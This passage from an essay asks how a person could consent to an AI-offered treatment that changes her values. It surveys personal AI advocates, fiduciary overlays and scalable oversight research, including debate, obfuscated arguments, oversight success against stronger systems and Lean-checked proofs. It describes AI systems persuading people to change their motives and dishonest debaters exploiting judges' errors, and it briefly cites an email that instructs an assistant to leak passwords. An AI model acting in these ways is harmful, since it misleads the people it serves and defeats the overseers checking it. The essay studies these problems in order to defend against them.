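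The intermediary's permission would take the place of a parent's. Unlike a parent or guardian, the intermediary could block the treatment but not impose it. It should be able to refuse permission only because of the further change. Ines understands a 3% risk of death, so an intermediary that refused because of that risk would be overruling a decision she is competent to make. This limit would be hard to enforce, because an overcautious intermediary could always claim that its reason was the further change, and Ines could not check.

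Her veto is the most robust part of the package, because she can refuse without understanding the change. Her refusal would be final, unlike that of a child in a study offering a benefit available only through the study. But the veto protects her only from treatment she doesn't want. She badly wants twenty more healthy years, and a misleading account of the change could win her agreement as easily as an honest one. A child's assent has the same weakness, which is why the American rules also require a parent's permission, a board's review and a limit on risk.

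The ceiling should not apply to the risk of death, because Ines can judge that for herself. If she would otherwise live another 30 years and the treatment killed a proportion *p* of patients, her average gain before allowing for the further change would be 20(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 20 − 50*p* healthy years. That is 18.5 years at the stated 3%, and it falls to zero only at 40%. Under a flat ceiling of 1%, she would lose that whole gain. American boards would not apply a flat ceiling to a treatment that might benefit the patient, because they weigh the risk against the benefit.

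A ceiling on the further change would be more useful but is much harder to define. People understand "minimal risk" because they know the risks of daily life, but the change resembles nothing in daily life. The ceiling would have to be defined by effects that people can observe. For example, Ines could require that fewer than 1 in 100 earlier patients had stopped caring about their families. Independent observers could test this much as they would test the adviser's predictions, by following about 300 patients like her and finding no such case. But after two years of follow-up they could not rule out an effect that appears in the tenth year, and they would not record an effect that nobody had thought to look for.

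Reversibility would protect her against some of these mistakes, but it wouldn't help the 3 in 100 who die in the first year. For the others, it might work best if the change wore off unless the proposer renewed it, because an antidote would be no use if the change removed her wish to take it. She could arrange beforehand for the proposer to renew the change only if her sister and her doctor agreed that she still cared about the things she had listed.

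Suppose that after a year Ines wants the renewal and her sister says no. Ines may still be competent, and her sister would be denying her another nineteen healthy years because of instructions that Ines now rejects. Ines would keep her right to refuse treatment, but her sister would have much of a guardian's power over the most important decision of her life. If the treated Ines had the final word instead, the treatment could change her values in a way that made her want to renew it. She would have to choose between these dangers before the treatment, without knowing which was greater.

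The treatment on offer is permanent, so the package would forbid it. This might be right if a temporary version were possible and the proposer had not developed one. If no temporary version could exist, Ines would lose 18.5 healthy years on average because of the rule, perhaps to protect her from a change she would have found trivial. Surgeons permanently remove organs every day, but their patients understand the loss and consent to it. An exception for Ines would have to rest on someone else's assurance that her loss would be small.

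The intermediary would have to give that assurance, which is where the comparison with children is weakest. Parents and review boards understand a child's study better than the child does, and other adults can question their reasoning. Ines's intermediary would have to be another AI system, whose judgement of the further change no human board could check. Even if the intermediary were right and the change did no harm, Ines would have assented to that part of the treatment without giving informed consent to it.

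## Proposals for personal AI advocates

Ines needs an AI system that can follow the further change and that acts for her alone. Nobody has built an advocate for decisions like hers, but several writers have proposed systems that would do part of what she needs. Most of these proposals concern work, shopping or online scams, so this section first sets out what Ines would want from an advocate.

### What an advocate would do for Ines

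The advocate would begin by learning what Ines cares about. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, Lang (2025) suggests that AI advisers tailored to one person learn from both what that person says and records of what they do. People can lack insight into themselves, and records show what someone did but not what it meant to them. If Ines says that her family matters most but her calendar shows that she works through every holiday, the advocate should ask her about it rather than assume that the calendar reflects her priorities.

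Next, the advocate would question the proposer. Whitt (2025), in *Rise of the Knowmebots*, wants people to use personal AI systems to question and contest the decisions that corporate and government AI systems make about them. This requires a technical connection between the two systems, which he calls vertical interoperability. An advocate that could read only the proposer's brochure would know little more than Ines does. With such a connection, it could ask thousands of questions in the proposer's own concepts, including whether there is a version of the treatment without the further change.

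The advocate would then check the answers. Suppose the 3% death rate comes from 300 earlier patients, nine of whom died. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.6%, but even at 5.6% Ines would gain about 17 healthy years on average, before allowing for the further change. Suppose the advocate also finds that the proposer lost touch with another 30 of the 300. If they all died, the rate was 13% and the average gain falls to 13.5 years. The treatment would still be worthwhile on average, though Ines might well refuse a 13% risk of dying. The further change would be the hardest part to check, because it can't be counted from records as deaths can.

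The advocate would also explain whatever it could. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay about a future with superintelligent AI, describes Alice, who runs a company whose research she cannot follow. Her AI assistant, Bob, builds models and demonstrations overnight to show how the research affects things she does understand, and AI systems from a different company check his work. Alice can make decisions about a new data centre without knowing how the machines inside it work. This is a good way to explain a mechanism, but with the further change, the advocate should also tell Ines where its explanation stops.

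Its recommendation could resemble the "deep briefing" in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which proposes AI tools to help people make decisions. The user gets a short summary of the main options and trade-offs, with a confidence level for each point, and can expand any part, or change an assumption and rerun the analysis. Ines could see whether the advice changed if she expected to live another 15 years, instead of 30, without the treatment.

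Finally, the advocate might act for Ines. The proposer could revise its offer a hundred times in an afternoon, faster than she could read them, so she could authorise her advocate to turn down any version with a risk of death above 5% and bring her the best of the rest. She should limit its power to refuse as well as its power to sign, because a mistaken refusal could deprive her of 18.5 healthy years. For example, she could require a list of every offer it had turned down and make the final decision on anything permanent herself.

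### Guardian AIs and AI delegates

Bostrom and Shulman worry that powerful AI systems, or people using them, could persuade humans of almost anything, including changes to their own motives. They suggest requiring people to use a guardian AI when dealing with an extremely persuasive system. AI guardians could also help people evaluate other AI systems' arguments. Bostrom and Shulman also propose restricting certain kinds of mental modification and strengthening standards of informed consent. They list these ideas tentatively and do not say how a guardian would work or what the stronger standards would require.

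For Ines, a guardian might receive everything the proposer said and pass on the content in neutral language, so that the proposer's tone could not determine her decision. A stronger standard might require an independent system to examine any treatment that could change a person's motives and then give the person a month to reconsider.

The guardian would find it hard to decide which arguments to remove, because an argument can be persuasive by exploiting a weakness or by being right, and "you would have twenty more years with the people you love" may do both. Ines would lose the best reason to accept if the guardian removed that sentence, but it would not protect her if it removed nothing. She might prefer a guardian that let every argument through and added comments, although the comments could also sway her.

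*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower danger, in which governments and companies may serve people less once AI systems can supply what they need. They serve people now partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. Among other remedies, the paper suggests developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition that is replacing humans. It discusses this idea in only one sentence and doesn't explain how it would work.

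Another remedy on the same list is to require AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can still navigate law, institutions and science themselves. A strict version of this requirement would forbid Ines's treatment, just as the ants' rule forbade the antifungal. With a delegate, she could consider the treatment, but she would have to rely on the delegate's understanding.

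### Guardian angels

Gwern Branwen, a writer known for long essays on AI, describes the most detailed mechanism in *Guardian Angels* (2026). He argues that ordinary chatbots have one fixed personality for everybody and forget most of what users teach them. He proposes training a separate language model for each person until it imitates that person's values, preferences and personality.

The model would first train on everything available about its user, such as emails, chat logs and notes. It would then keep training on each new piece of text as it ran, a technique called dynamic evaluation. Mixing in some older general data would keep it from losing its other abilities. Several slightly different copies could run side by side. When their predictions of what the user would want differed, the system would prompt her for an answer and train on it. Branwen expects the user to get many questions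 at first and eventually only a few hard ones each day.

He also thinks such a model would be harder to trick. A general-purpose assistant was built to follow almost any instruction from almost anyone, so it may comply with an email that tells it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. A model of one particular person would treat the email as something to read rather than an order, and nothing in the model would suggest that she wants to send her passwords.

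Branwen sets three design principles. The system must amplify its user and not replace her, nobody else may use it to steer her, and it should help her develop her own character and ideals. He tells designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month at 2026 prices, and he expects the cost to fall. In summer 2026 he was exploring a first prototype, a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters trained on about a gigabyte of his own writing. One test is whether it can turn a single sentence into an essay he would publish unchanged. *Guardian Angels* includes no results, so it is too early to judge how well the method works, even for a user with an unusually large archive.

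This design would work well for much of Ines's decision. It could learn how she feels about risk, pain and dependence, and ask her when it was unsure. But relying on her answers is a serious weakness when it comes to the further change, because she has none to give. Branwen does not claim that the design solves this problem. He wants to make people about a hundred times more productive, and he thinks a guardian angel probably could not oversee millions of superintelligent systems.

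### A fiduciary overlay

In 2026 Anthony Aguirre, first author on *AI loyalty*, made a more modest proposal. Companies that build powerful assistants have interests of their own, and he expects them to evade much of the pressure that tests and certificates can create, so he suggested separating loyalty from capability. Any company's assistant could do the work, while a separate service, which he calls a fiduciary overlay, would read the conversation and warn the user if, for example, the assistant was flattering her, had a conflict of interest, sounded too confident or was probably making things up. She would then decide what to do.

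The newly founded Allodial Foundation is trying to build such an overlay with the Future of Life Foundation. It invited researchers to apply for $50,000 grants to work out how to detect these failures during a conversation, and planned to choose the projects by 2 October.

The overlay's great advantage for Ines is that it might not need to understand the further change. It could notice that the proposer had described the change as trivial on Monday and serious on Thursday, or had grown more enthusiastic each time she hesitated. A much simpler system could do this, and humans could test it on conversations about ordinary subjects. But a proposer could be consistent, modest and polite and still be wrong about what the change would do to her.

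False alarms could also make the warnings useless. Suppose 5 in 100 of the proposer's answers have a real problem, and the overlay catches four of them but also objects to 10% of the 95 good answers. Roughly 70% of its 13 or 14 warnings would be mistaken, and Ines might soon ignore them all.

Forethought suggests a way to reduce this problem in its version of a guardian angel, which watches the user instead of another AI system. When the user seems about to do something she might regret, it matches its response to the danger. It can do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a gentle question, give a detailed warning or, if she has agreed, alert someone she trusts. An overlay could grade its warnings in the same way and interrupt Ines only if the proposer contradicted itself about something that could affect her decision.

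### Copying Ines or serving her

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) proposes AI agents that would serve their users as a lawyer serves clients, without copying them as Branwen's guardian angel does. The paper distinguishes a representative, who acts for one principal, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who moves between two sides. Its "agent advocates" would represent only the user and run on her own device or an encrypted private cloud.

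Branwen argues for copying the user because people could trust a system as much as they trust themselves if it shared all their values. A good copy would have the same goals as its user, so it would not need the training, duties or supervision that a representative needs to stay loyal.

A copy of Ines would share her weaknesses as well as her values, so it might interpret the proposer's answers as hopefully as she would. If the copy were extended until it could follow the further change, it might also no longer value what she values, which is the same problem that substituted judgment has. A representative can keep its understanding of the change separate from its record of her values, so it seems the better choice for judging the proposal.

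A copy might be more useful after the treatment. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved version of a digital mind could observe the effects of a later change to that mind and then approve or veto the change. Ines has no saved version, but a model trained on her before the treatment could partly serve as one. If the treatment were temporary, her sister and her doctor could consult this model when deciding whether the treated Ines still cared about the things she had listed.

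The copy would have to stop learning on the day of the treatment. A guardian angel that kept training on the treated Ines would learn her new values, and after a few months it would find nothing strange about her. But a frozen copy would also object to ordinary changes. If Ines made a close friend or lost her faith during that year, the copy could mistake the effects for damage caused by the treatment.

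### The Anchoring Problem

Advisers that learn a person's values face this difficulty even when no strange treatment is involved. Lang calls it the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" and hold on to the values its user started with, but if it holds on too firmly, it will miss real changes in her. It can instead "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever she now values or hopes to become, but if it adjusts too readily, it will go along with every whim and excuse.

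Lang's adviser would build two models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she wants to be. Its advice would aim to bring the first closer to the second. For example, a user who wants to be a vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host has offered her. The adviser reminds her of her ambition, and she replies that this isn't who she is. Lang sees three possible explanations:

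| Explanation | What the user says | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser misread her | She never held that value | Correct its models |
| Her values have changed | She no longer holds it | Update its models |
| She is giving in to temptation or does not know herself well | Either of these, mistakenly or insincerely | Discuss her reasons before it changes anything |

A real change of mind can sound exactly like an excuse. Lang uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's work to tell them apart. Someone with one free day who must choose between a hike and a concert has two compatible values and too little time. The vegetarian's two outlooks contradict each other, because from one of them the taste of meat is no reason to eat it. In such cases, Lang thinks the adviser should normally support the outlook the person endorses on reflection, but still let her challenge it. A better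 value may begin as the weaker one, as when Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to do so.

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the user and the adviser give each other reasons. An abrupt, major change with no obvious cause needs more explanation than a small one. The adviser can withhold its agreement and ask more questions, but it cannot veto the user's choice.

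Suppose Ines has told her advocate that she has spent years trying to become less afraid of death. The person she hopes to be might not want the treatment very much. Her advocate should point this out, since fear may be affecting her decision, and she may be glad of the reminder. The advocate should then accept her answer, and may sign if she still wants the treatment. Consent waives a right that belongs to Ines as she is now, so the person she hopes to become cannot give or refuse it for her.

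Co-reasoning is less reliable after the treatment. Lang suggests that someone who feels she is betraying herself is probably giving in to temptation, while someone who feels estranged from an old value has probably outgrown it. A treatment that removed Ines's attachment to her family might leave her feeling estranged from that attachment, with no sense of betrayal. Using Lang's signs, the advocate would correctly conclude that her values had genuinely changed, but it could not tell whether the cause was her own reasons or the treatment. To find out, it could compare her with other patients. If most of them lost the same attachment within weeks, the treatment would be the likely cause.

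### Coordinating against organisations

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, written later by a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, argues that personal representatives would help somewhat but would not solve gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments will have AI systems too. A company can design its systems to share information and follow a single strategy, while representatives of millions of people with different aims may struggle to act together. Individuals could therefore lose influence even as their own tools improve. The author thinks they also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

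Kapoor and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that people rarely act together against large online platforms because it takes too much effort, and that agent advocates could do some of that work. A reader of the essay adds that AI representatives could coordinate much better than human negotiators if they shared some values. Another reader proposes giving every citizen an equally powerful AI representative in a government-run assembly with fixed rules of debate.

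Patients like Ines could benefit from pooling information even if they had few values in common. Suppose the further change makes 1 in 1,000 people lose all interest in their friends. An advocate that followed only Ines would almost certainly never discover this. If the advocates of 3,000 patients pooled their records, the chance of seeing at least one case would be 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. In exchange, the patients would give up some privacy.

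Bargaining together would be harder. The same advocates might refuse the treatment until the proposer offered a version without the further change. Ines could wait, but a patient with six months to live could not, and the proposer could treat the most desperate patients first. The objection is therefore stronger against advocates as negotiators than as investigators.

### Unequal advocates

Wealthier people could buy better advocates. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inequality in whether people have an AI agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. A rich patient might send fifty agents to investigate the proposer in parallel while Ines had one. But Sharp and colleagues note that extra agents add much less when they are all alike, so a few different ones might be almost as useful as fifty copies.

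The gap could also matter more than similar gaps do now. The essay on AI representatives points out that someone who sues a large company today faces other humans, whom she can sometimes outwit. A cheap AI model would have less chance of outwitting an expensive one, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents do worse in negotiations. The paper leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequalities, since AI agents could also free people from much of the power that online platforms have over them.

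Sharp and colleagues think cheaper or public agents could narrow some gaps, for instance by filling in forms and claiming benefits for people who cannot afford professional help. Basic agents may become good enough for most purposes even if the best ones remain expensive. Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. They also suggest users could tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents.

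This last idea would not help Ines. The proposer can offer her the treatment because it is so capable, and an advocate that refused to deal with more capable systems would also have to refuse the treatment.

Public provision is more promising for her. An advocate checking a proposal mainly needs to be good enough to follow it, and a rich patient's better advocate takes nothing away from Ines. This differs from haggling over a price, where each agent's result depends on how good the other is. She also needs the most capable system for only one decision. At Branwen's suggested price, a guardian angel would cost at least $12,000 a year, but a health service could lend each patient an excellent advocate for a few weeks, as legal aid pays for a lawyer during a trial. The borrowed advocate would have less information about her than one she had used for years, so she might let it query her everyday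 assistant about her values.

### Keeping pace with the proposer

An advocate also has to be capable enough to follow the proposer, which may keep improving. Branwen suggests replacing the advocate's underlying model regularly. His system would store everything the user had said and done in a permanent log, so each new model could learn about her from the beginning. He notes that openly available models have historically been 6 to 12 months behind the best private ones, so an advocate built on an open model would usually be behind a proposer built on the newest private model.

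Such a delay may matter less to Ines than to someone defending herself against hackers, whose attacks keep changing. Her advocate has to understand only the treatment already offered, so it doesn't need to match what the proposer can do a year later. If an independent system could follow the further change in nine months, Ines could wait. She is 58 and, as far as anyone knows, not seriously ill, so she would probably lose at most a few months of the benefit. She could ask the proposer to keep the offer open and unchanged, and treat a refusal as a warning sign.

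Waiting will not help if no independent system ever catches up. *What Success Might Look Like* suggests that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it, just as a shopper can tell that a kettle is broken without knowing how to make one. An advocate somewhat weaker than the proposer might therefore still be able to check its work. But the shopper can judge the kettle because they know what it is for. An advocate that lacked the concept of the further change could test only its visible effects, and Ines could do much of that with human help.

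### Losing the ability to judge

The last objection is that people who rely on an advocate may become worse at deciding for themselves. Branwen describes a great-aunt who no longer trusted herself to spot telephone scams and let her daughter screen all her calls. He takes this as an argument for guardian angels, because he expects to need similar protection from AI systems before long. The example also shows a drawback, since he could reach his great-aunt only through her daughter when he needed to ask her a favour.

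Lang accepts that an adviser could change the values it is meant to serve. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, so a user might believe what her adviser told her about herself and then change to fit that description. He expects the danger to be greatest for people who are impressionable, isolated and constantly asking for advice. Sharp and colleagues add that people with few other sources of help will probably depend most on AI agents, and will suffer most when an agent is bad or stops working.

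Lang replies that advertisers, politicians and friends already influence people's values, often with less consent. Users could choose how forcefully their adviser spoke, and it would make only cautious statements of fact by default. Sharp and colleagues note that agents could explain their reasoning and teach users to do more for themselves. These measures would help people who want to keep practising, though many would probably choose the quicker answer.

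The proposals also disagree about how much the user should do. Branwen regards every question to the user as a burden that must be justified by what the system learns from the answer. Lang wants the user to reason with her adviser because only she can make some decisions. Branwen's approach makes sense for sorting email. Lang's is better for a permanent change to Ines herself, because an advocate that correctly predicted she would sign would still not have her consent.

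Ines could protect her own judgement by writing down what she was inclined to do, and why, before she read the advocate's recommendation. If the advocate disagreed, she could ask which of her reasons it thought was mistaken. Someone who had let an advocate make her decisions for twenty years might find this hard, so she would do well to practise on smaller decisions first.

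## Whether advisers help people judge what they cannot work out themselves

Ines makes the final decision, so she needs more from her advocate than a recommendation. Researchers have tried to improve people's own judgement by having AI systems teach them, argue in front of them, give them proofs that a computer can check, or explain things more simply. Some of Ines's questions are much easier than others. She may want to know how the treatment acts on her immune system, whether the death rate is really only 3 in 100 patients, whether she will still love her children afterwards, and what the further change is.

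### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

The best evidence that people can learn from a far stronger machine is the chess experiment that Hewitt and colleagues cite. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the inner workings of AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess, for the patterns behind its plans. They kept only patterns that another AI system could learn from examples and that did not already seem to be present in games between humans. They then collected positions in which AlphaZero's plan relied on one of these patterns.

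Four grandmasters first tried to find AlphaZero's move in puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody defined the concepts for them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards (new puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
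| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The gains ranged from 6 to 42 percentage points, and the group's total rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. The fourth player's gain was a single puzzle, which could easily be luck. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

Much of AlphaZero's knowledge did not transfer, since the grandmasters still missed more than half of the new puzzles. In their written comments, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one, perhaps because they fell back on strategies they knew. The concepts were also fairly close to what the grandmasters knew. Many combined familiar chess ideas in ways that broke the usual strategic rules, such as giving up the queen for a long-term advantage.

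Similar teaching might help Ines learn how the treatment acts on her immune system, though she would start much further behind than a grandmaster. It is unlikely to help with the further change, which the proposer has already tried and failed to teach her. The experiment also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is reasonable for so strong a player. But if Ines practised on puzzles marked by her adviser, she would learn to agree with her adviser and still not know whether it was right.

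### AI explanations for patients

Most patients need clear explanations of familiar concepts rather than new concepts, and AI systems are already good at writing such explanations. *Large Language Model−Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent Documentation for Common Procedures* (Decker, Trang and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 descriptions of the risks, benefits and alternatives of six common operations. The chatbot's descriptions were more readable, complete and accurate than the surgeons'.

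Making a consent form easier to read does not necessarily leave patients better informed. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review, describes a project in which GPT-4 rewrote consent forms from 15 academic medical centres, lowering the median reading level from grade 13.9 (university level) to grade 8.9. But the studies of rewritten forms in the review did not show that patients understood more or made better decisions.

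Letting patients ask questions looks more promising. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* describes a randomised trial by Aydin and colleagues on coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Some patients had the usual consent process with a doctor, and others asked an early GPT model their questions. The second group understood the risks significantly better. This was one trial of one procedure. A doctor with enough time could have explained the same risks, so the chatbot's main advantage may have been that patients could spend longer with it.

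Ines could use a tool like this to learn about the death rate, the recovery and what happens if she refuses, but not about the further change.

### Two advisers who disagree

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, who may be a person, decides which is right. The judge does not have to work out the answer alone. The researchers hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, so that the honest debater would usually win.

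Suppose one system tells Ines that the treatment leaves people's attachment to their families intact. A second system points out that eleven earlier patients stopped visiting their children within a year. With only the first system to question, Ines might never have learned about these patients, because she probably wouldn't have thought to look for them. Now she can ask to see the records.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. They have the system argue for the wrong answer about half the time.

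The results up to 2024 were mixed. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who simply answered the question. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

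Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom were sceptical. Each person judged whether a claim was true, questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant over three rounds, then judged the claim again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 consultancy sessions.

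The average for consultancy combines two very different results. When the consultant argued for the right answer, people chose correctly in about 84% of sessions, compared with about 37% when it argued for the wrong one. On these figures, a consultant that argued for the right answer 70% of the time would have done as well as the debate, since 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37% is about 70%. A more reliable consultant would have done better. Ines therefore gains most from a debate when she doesn't know how far to trust a single adviser. If she has good evidence that her adviser is nearly always right, a second system assigned to contradict it could mislead her.

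Carro and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known topics such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They designed the experiment so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose the correct statement out of two 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy made no significant difference. The improvement from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

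It is also unclear how much the judges learned about the topic. When Carro and colleagues asked them about a related fact that the debate had not covered, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Groups did better than individuals. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when people judged separately and researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. If Ines asks her sister, her doctor and a friend to read a debate about the treatment, each of them should write down a verdict before they discuss it.

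She might prefer to let a simpler AI system that she trusts judge the debate for her. The evidence that this works is weaker. Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors.

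In all these experiments, the judges could understand the statements they were choosing between. Ines could use a debate to find out whether she would be in pain, whether she would still love her children or whether the proposer had lost track of some patients. In a debate about the nature of the further change, both sides would rely on a concept she lacks, and she could judge them by little except their manner. She might do slightly better with a debate about whether the change is worse for her than losing two healthy years, because she understands that question. But the debate would help only if it led to evidence she could judge.

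### Arguments too long to check

A debater can also win by hiding a mistake in a long argument. Suppose the claim that the treatment spares Ines's memory depends on 100 steps, and one of them is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument and have already seen it in experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different roles for the two systems. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks one of his estimates and argues that it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge.

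Bob no longer has to find the mistake. In the memory example, he could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the probability that the whole argument is sound is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so Ines should not rely on it. To defend the argument, Alice has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, and she can't do this if she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

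The method guarantees that an honest estimator can win against any incorrect argument from a dishonest prover, but it guarantees that a correct argument will win only if the argument is stable, which roughly means that tiny changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion. The memory argument is very unstable. If Bob had given each step 99.9% instead of 99%, its chance of being sound would have been about 90%. An honest Alice might therefore fail to convince Ines of something true, and Ines might refuse a treatment that would not have harmed her memory. These are mathematical results about idealised debaters, and they still require a human who can judge the last small claim, which no human can do if that claim is about the further change.

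Ines could also check a single adviser herself, one claim at a time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) works out when this is reliable, given that people sometimes carry out checks incorrectly. If a check lets a false claim through at most 30% of the time and the person makes a mistake at most 10% of the time, a false claim survives one round at most 40% of the time and five independent rounds at most about 1% of the time.

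This would suit the question about deaths, because Ines could pick a few earlier patients at random and telephone their families. For the further change, nobody could say how often a check would miss a false claim, so extra rounds of checking would make her more confident without good reason.

### How large a gap a judge can cope with

Debate may stop working when the systems are much more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating E_G and the system it oversees has rating E_H, the overseer's chance of success is

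p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings, p is 50%. If the overseer's rating is 400 points lower, p is 1/11, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues had AI models from early 2025 debate one another, with other models as judges. On most of their question sets, more capable models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters, which favours oversight by capable judges. But they estimate that when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general capability, oversight by debate would succeed only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. For three other games, in which random play almost never succeeds, they estimate success rates between 9.4% and 13.5% at the same gap. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

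They also consider a chain of AI systems in which each system checks a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, helps to check the next. In one numerical example, the strongest system is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general capability and 300 points ahead in the oversight task. Each extra point of general capability adds one point to a system's rating in the task, whichever role it plays.

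With no system in between, the overseer is 300 points behind, and its chance of success is 1/(1 + 10^0.75), or 15.1%. Now add one system halfway between them, 250 points above the first overseer in general capability. It is only 50 points ahead of the first overseer in the task, and as an overseer it is only 50 points behind the strongest system. Each check has a 42.9% chance of success, and both must succeed:

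| Number of checks | Overseer's disadvantage at each check | Chance that each check succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 points | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 points (an advantage) | 54.8% | 16.4% |

Two checks are best, because a third makes each check easier but adds another chance of failure. Even with two, the chain fails more than four times in five. The ratings in this example are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. But the same trade-off applies to any chain of AI systems that Ines might use to vet her adviser, so she cannot fix a large gap just by adding more systems.

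### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers much stronger help. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent of a square table of numbers is far harder to compute than the determinant, although the two calculations look almost the same. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are quick ways to compute the determinant of a very large table. Valiant's conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, implies that there is no comparably quick way to compute the permanent using only additions and multiplications.

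In November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another a few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that the version for the proof checker Lean has roughly 73,000 lines. Because Lean checked the proof, someone who could not follow a page of the paper can still know that the theorem is true.

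They do have to understand the theorem's statement. Anthropic's result is that, for large enough n, computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c. This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, because n^k equals 2^(k log n) when the logarithm is to base 2, and (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than log n. But the theorem does not give a value for c, so no one can use it to calculate how many operations a 50 × 50 table needs.

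The name could also mislead people, because it resembles P ≠ NP, the much more famous conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The new theorem does not settle that conjecture, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Methods that use only additions and multiplications may be much weaker than ordinary computer programs. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says the result raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%, a kind of judgement that Lean cannot make.

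A person also has to know that the statement in Lean matches the one in plain language. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, so people would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a company defined "patient" so that nobody qualified, it could easily prove that its treatment never harms a patient.

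Such mismatches are a practical concern. Xena reports that OpenAI released about 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and that the code for around 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) identifies the main worry as a mistake in translating the theorem into Lean, rather than a bug in Lean. Checking the translation can take a lot of work. For example, the Lean statement of the theorem classifying finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

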